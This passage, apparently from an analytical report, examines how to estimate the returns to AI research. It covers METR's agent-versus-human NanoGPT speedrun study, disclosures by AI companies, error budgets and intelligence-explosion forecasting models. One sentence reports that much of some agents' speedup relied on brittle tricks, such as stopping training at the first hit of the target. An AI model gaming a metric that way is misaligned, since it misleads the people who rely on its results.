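Other experiments would improve the measure of progress. Ho and Whitfill want to know how much of it comes from better data, and the cleanest test is to train four models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. Suppose they need the following amounts of compute to reach the same performance:

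| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms | 100 | 25 |
| New algorithms | 50 | 5 |

New data saves a factor of 4 with the old algorithms and a factor of 10 with the new ones. Data therefore accounts for between 46% and 77% of the total 20-fold gain, on a logarithmic scale. If r is 1 with all progress included, it falls to between 0.23 and 0.54 when the data gains are removed. The experiment would measure how much the gains from data and algorithms depend on each other, but the analyst would still have to decide how to divide the joint gain.

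Retesting old innovations at several scales would show how much of their benefit depended on growing compute. A researcher could train models with and without an innovation at, say, four sizes, each with ten times the compute of the last. If the compute saving is the same at every size, past progress is a reasonable guide to what researchers could achieve on fixed chips. The largest size would account for about 90% of the compute used in the experiment. Testing at the scale of the leading models requires as much compute as the leading companies use, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations could do this.

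### METR's comparison of agents and people

*Expenditure Horizon*, METR's study from July 2026, compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. If people need $2,500 for each 1% speed-up and an agent achieves a speed-up of S(x)% with x dollars, the horizon is the x at which S(x) = x/2,500. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so above the horizon it is cheaper to hire people.

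METR made the comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The six records that METR discussed with two contributors took about 142 hours and improved training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates for the whole contest averaged 10 hours for each 1%. METR multiplied these by 1.58 to match the contributors' own figures, which gave the earlier figure of 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

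The 95% interval for that correction factor implies a cost of between $1,600 and $3,900. The true cost could be higher still, because one contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported.

METR then had six AI models try to beat a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, giving each a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. It ran each model only once but timed every claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when retimed. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 of labour would have bought a speed-up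 of about 4%.

Returns diminished quickly, although the newer models were still improving. Each doubling of their spending brought a roughly constant further gain, even in the thousands of dollars, whereas people would need only another $2,500 for each further 1% gain. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adopting. Much of the rest relied on brittle tricks, such as stopping training when the model first reached the target.

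The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The repeated timings reduce measurement noise, but they can't show how much a second run of the same model would differ. Each model had only one run, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be luck. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money. Agents had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks cheaper experiments would probably not have led to much larger speed-ups.

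The study provides evidence about how well agents working alone can replace researchers, which a forecast of automated research needs in addition to r. It does not cover people working with agents, a combination that could be much more productive. The Decoder points out that it also omits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. In a note published three days later, METR (2026) suggests that new models may make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that older models could hardly have reached on any budget.

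OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69% on an internal NanoGPT test, compared with 2.65% for GPT-5.5. The increase suggests rapid improvement, but the results table lists no budgets. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%, more than the flagship Sol, so the test may be noisy.

### Records that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like from AI companies. The main items that bear on r are:

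| Record | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of efficiency | Uncertain estimates |
| Yearly research spending, by input | Growth of effort and the weight on each input | Estimates for single years |
| Research staff, by role and seniority | Growth of research labour | Estimates of total staff |
| Inference compute used for research | Growth of AI labour | Partial figures from OpenAI |
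| Efficiency at several scales | Dependence of progress on compute | Small experiments |

Companies would also need to publish a price index for their research inputs, so that analysts could tell how much of the growth in spending came from more research and how much from higher prices.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, several of which would fill the same gaps. Their headcount would exclude product developers and business, marketing and legal staff, which would correct the main flaw in existing counts. They consider this count fairly easy to compile, since personnel departments already have the records. Measuring yearly gains in compute efficiency could be harder, because companies might have to train extra models they would never release.

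They warn that headcount alone is a poor indicator of automation. AI tools can make researchers more valuable until AI can do all of their tasks, so companies might keep hiring even as AI takes over much of the work.

### What companies have disclosed so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures, mostly about how much they use AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported on staff productivity. OpenAI has also reported how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often they have to intervene in an agent's work. These figures help to estimate how much AI adds to research effort, but not how much progress that effort produces.

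In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share itself. The share cannot have started above 1%, but by July it could have been 2% or 50%. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not measure research progress.

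A September report from OpenAI gives a better idea of the level. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a chart from it in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 a day. If experimental compute costs twice as much as staff, as in Ho and Whitfill's weights, AI labour would be about 14% of research spending. If researchers earn four times that wage, the share would be about 4%. The 5% weight assumed in earlier examples is therefore plausible, though perhaps too low by now.

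The chart also shows a sharp change in effort of the kind that could reveal λ. Spending was about $165 a day in July and more than tripled within weeks. But Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, better software caused the extra effort, and a simple comparison of progress before and after would be biased.

In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One of its supporting figures was 3.1 workdays of agent activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's count of researchers includes support staff and that its success rates leave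 out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Anthropic's best-known figure, an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor, is just as hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Estimating r requires a yearly series for efficiency with matching research spending, which neither company's figures include.

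Companies also choose what to publish. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to advertise efficiency gains and lagging ones to keep quiet. Suppose that every year efficiency doubles at three companies and quadruples at two, while effort triples at all five. If only the two fastest publish, outsiders will calculate an r of 1.26, although the average across all five is 0.88.

If companies reported confidentially to governments, which then published industry totals, this bias would be avoided and fewer commercial secrets would be revealed. But totals would also hide the differences between companies that could help researchers estimate λ and β separately.

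### Why a short experiment says little about β

Suppose one group of teams has twice the staff of another, λ is 0.4, and both groups keep their staff constant. Suppose also that efficiency in the smaller group initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. After six months, the larger group will have made 29% more progress if β is 0.4 and 27% more if β is 1. No realistic experiment could detect that two-point difference. Even after five years, the figures would be 20% and 15%.

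The slowdown within each group would be easier to see. With staff held constant for a year, the pace of progress would fall to 78% of its starting level if β is 0.4 and to 59% if β is 1. But random assignment does not rule out other causes of change over time, such as a useful idea from outside the company, which could speed up every team and hide the slowdown.

Supporters of experiments can reply that an experimental estimate of λ can be combined with historical growth rates to find β, which equals λ g_I/g_A in balanced growth. Any percentage error in λ would produce the same percentage error in β. Knowing both exponents would improve forecasts of how fast progress would change, but r would still depend on the historical growth rates and all their problems.

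### Are small tasks representative?

The experiments that outsiders can afford may give the wrong answer for the largest AI companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each of the two contributors spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 in total on compute for their records. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If that means b/a is close to zero, the formula above gives returns to researchers alone of about 1.3. If b/a is 2 at OpenAI, as its spending suggests, the returns there are 0.32. An analyst who applied the speedrun's answer to OpenAI could therefore forecast that progress would speed up when it would actually slow down.

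METR replies that work on small tasks has produced methods that matter elsewhere. Contestants invented the Muon optimiser for the speedrun, and developers have since adopted it widely. METR also expects that some research at leading companies, such as making models more efficient to run, is cheap to check. Small experiments could be informative about that work, but less so about new pretraining methods, because a company may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run to assess them.

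### Public contests as a record of β

Long-running contests could provide some evidence on β that short experiments cannot. METR considers them most useful when the task resembles real AI research and many people have contributed over time, which gives a rough idea of the effort behind each gain. The speedrun also fixes the hardware for the final training run, so its record is better evidence than company data of how progress slows without larger models.

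The existing data are too incomplete to give a reliable estimate of β. As described earlier, β is about zero if the analysis starts in 2025 and about 1.9 if it includes the first records. A change in the source of ideas may explain part of that difference. METR estimates that a borrowed technique took about two hours of work for each 1% speed-up, while an original one took roughly eight times as long. As contestants ran out of techniques to borrow, each 1% speed-up would have taken more work even if original ideas had become no harder to find.

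Better data on effort would be easy to collect. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up, so logs of those ten people's hours, including time spent on failed ideas, would cover most of the direct effort. They would also have to log what they spend on AI, because agents had received credit for four recent records by April 2026 and a count of human hours would leave out the agents' work.

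## How much uncertainty remains when the errors are combined

An estimate of r contains errors from all these sources. Its total uncertainty depends on the size of each error and on how often the errors cancel out. No study gives a full set of sizes, so the ones used here only illustrate how the errors combine. An analyst who disagrees with one can replace it and repeat the calculation.

### An error budget

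Taking logarithms of the ratio estimate gives

log r = log g_A − log g_I

An error that doubles g_A doubles the estimate of r, and one that doubles g_I halves it. Time lags and unbalanced growth can make the ratio g_A/g_I differ from r even when both growth rates are correct, so each adds a separate term to the combined error.

Suppose each source could make the estimate too high or too low by the factor shown, with about a 90% chance that the error is no larger than that:

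| Source of error | Factor | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | 2 | Yearly gains of threefold and tenfold give an r of 1 and 2.1 |
| Sampling noise | 1.8 | The preferred equation for language models gives 1.60, with an interval of 0.87 to 2.97 |
| Input boundary (whose research counts) | 1.5 | Narrow and broad counts of corn research give 0.14 and 0.22 |
| Departure from balanced growth | 1.4 | A ratio of 1 can mean an r of 1.4 if progress is accelerating |
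| Time lag | 1.3 | Ignoring a one-year lag in a hiring surge can lower the estimate by 20% |

If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others. To combine them, the analyst squares the logarithm of each error's factor, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back from logarithms. The combined factor is 3.0, so an estimate of 1 is consistent with anything from 0.34 to 3.0.

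If all five errors are in the same direction, the factors multiply to 9.8, and the range is 0.10 to 9.8. This is close to a worst case, because every error would also have to reach its limit.

Treating the errors as fully independent understates the uncertainty, however, because a hiring boom can cause three of them together. Gains from the new staff arrive late, efficiency growth takes time to catch up with faster growth in effort, and the number of AI company staff grows faster than the wider research that those staff draw on. All three errors make the estimate too low. Adding their logarithms before combining them with the other two sources raises the combined uncertainty factor from 3.0 to 3.9. An analyst who knows this should also raise the central estimate, since widening the range alone would leave it too low.

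The result depends heavily on the chosen factors:

| Source of error | Small errors | Main case | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Sampling noise | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Input boundary | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Departure from balanced growth | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Time lag | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| **Combined, independent** | **1.8** | **3.0** | **6.4** |
| **Combined, same direction** | **3.3** | **9.8** | **52** |

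If the central estimate is 1, the chance that r is above the threshold is 50% in every column, because the errors are symmetrical. If the central estimate is 2.1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed on the log scale, the chance is 98% with small errors, 87% in the main case and 74% with large errors.

### Which fix would narrow the range most

The measure of progress contributes 41% of the combined variance in the main case and sampling noise 29%. The next table removes one source at a time, as if researchers had settled it completely:

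| Error removed | Combined factor | Range around an estimate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.34 to 3.0 |
| Measure of progress | 2.3 | 0.44 to 2.3 |
| Sampling noise | 2.5 | 0.40 to 2.5 |
| Input boundary | 2.7 | 0.37 to 2.7 |
| Departure from balanced growth | 2.8 | 0.36 to 2.8 |
| Time lag | 2.9 | 0.35 to 2.9 |
| Measure of progress and sampling noise | 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.8 |

No single fix helps much, because the remaining errors still dominate the total. Perfect knowledge of the lag would hardly change the range.

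The analyst has to choose a measure of progress that suits the forecast, and more data of the same kind would not determine which one to use. Sampling noise is easier to reduce, because AI companies could disclose the training compute of their recent models.

The ranking of the two largest sources of error is uncertain. The widest published interval for language models implies an r between 0.44 and 4.9, or a factor of about 3 in either direction. Using that factor for sampling noise makes noise the largest source, with 59% of the variance, and raises the combined uncertainty to a factor of 4.2.

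The table covers only the returns to all inputs together. By that measure, randomly assigning staff and compute to research teams looks like a poor investment, because it would mainly reduce the error in the inputs. But these experiments would also help show what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is a separate and possibly larger uncertainty.

### A conclusion that depends on r

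Cunningham and colleagues use r to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in human staff or compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set r to ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The third number, 6.5, is the slope from regressing models' ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. Using this slope assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does.

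The remaining number is the second, which they describe as the hardest to measure. The product reaches 1 when this number is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Since they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15% for the product to reach 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if upgrading from Opus 4.7 made its research about 15% more productive.

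To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. The gain per point is then (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, well below 1.

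If everything else stayed the same, tenfold yearly progress would reverse this result: r would be 2.1, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, and the product would rise to 1.18. The conclusion changes once yearly progress reaches about sevenfold, which is well within the 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold in Anson Ho's overview for Epoch AI. The main error budget gives an r between 0.34 and 3.0, so the required gain could be anywhere from 45% down to 5% per point.

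The reversal is fragile too, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, labour is only part of research. If staff have a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort by only 59%, or 2.9% per ECI point, and r would have to be about 5.3 for the condition to hold. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, r would have to be about 3.6 even if the whole productivity gain counted towards research effort.

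The 9% figure may also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold even if r is 1. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

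The reversal also disappears if the tenfold estimate is high only because it is based on the assumption that compute has a smaller effect on capability. The 6.5 would then fall to about 3.1, and the required gain would return to 15%.

Claude's scores provide a rough check on whether tenfold progress is consistent with the 6.5. With the 6.5 unchanged, tenfold progress means better software alone adds 15 ECI points a year (6.5 × ln 10), while threefold progress adds 7. METR had tested Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so the 16-point gain took at most 17 months, a rate of at least 11 points a year. If the true rate was close to 11 and training compute hardly grew, efficiency rose about 5.5-fold a year, which is below the sevenfold needed to change the conclusion. Growth in compute would lower that figure, and an earlier release date would raise it. Two models from one company are too few to settle the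 question, but they are a reason to doubt a calculation that raises g_A to tenfold and keeps the 6.5 unchanged.

### How forecasting models handle the uncertainty

Forecasters can let readers choose the values of uncertain parameters, as the economic model *GATE* does with the returns to research. Many instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times, draw each uncertain parameter at random from a chosen range for every run, and take the spread of the results as the forecast.

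*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) takes the second approach. According to a rival forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given performance to determine whether software progress would accelerate. The uncertainty about the measure of progress therefore also affects their forecast.

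Their range for another parameter, the limit on how efficient software could ever become, shows how such choices can go wrong. One of the two chose the range by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the results. In reply to a comment, he accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic accelerations.

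The AI Futures model has no single parameter equivalent to r in this role. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. Progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. This condition is m > β, where m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of efficiency at constant compute. The model sets λ to 1 for overall research effort, so r is 1/β and the condition is equivalent to m × r > 1.

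This replaces one uncertain number with two. The developers say that only some of their parameters are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". One developer's parameter choices give a 38% chance that taste alone would be enough.

He then adjusts the model's forecasts by hand. For the date when AI fully automates coding, he moves the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. He moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His experience with the previous version supports this caution. That version gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose 2030. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate.

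### Random error and a wrong model

A wide range for r expresses random error well. If noise has distorted an estimate of 1, a simulation that draws r from 0.34 to 3.0 will probably include the true value. Better data would let the forecaster narrow the range.

A wide range protects much less against a wrong model, because every draw uses the same equations. Under the law of motion with a constant r, fully automated research either keeps speeding up or slows down from the start. With a shortage of experimental compute, progress could instead run many times faster for a while and then stall. No constant r produces that path, so widening the range only adds more extreme accelerations and slowdowns.

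The AI Futures developers' median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later between versions of their model. They found that most of the shift came from changing how the model represents AI's contribution to research, rather than from new evidence.

Averaging several studies does not remove the problem if they all use the same law of motion. Erdil and colleagues say that statistical techniques cannot fully deal with uncertainty about the model, and that the problems of measuring inputs and outputs appear largely intractable with current methods.

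A forecaster can instead give some weight to each of several models. Suppose that in one model, better software proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. In a second model, experiments need as much compute as before and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, which raises the threshold to 3. With a central estimate of 1 and the main error budget, the chance of acceleration is 50% under the first model and about 5% under the second. If the forecaster weights the two models equally, the combined chance is 27%.

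Using the large errors instead more than doubles the combined factor but raises that figure only to 33%. Moving all the weight from one model to the other changes the figure by 45 percentage points.
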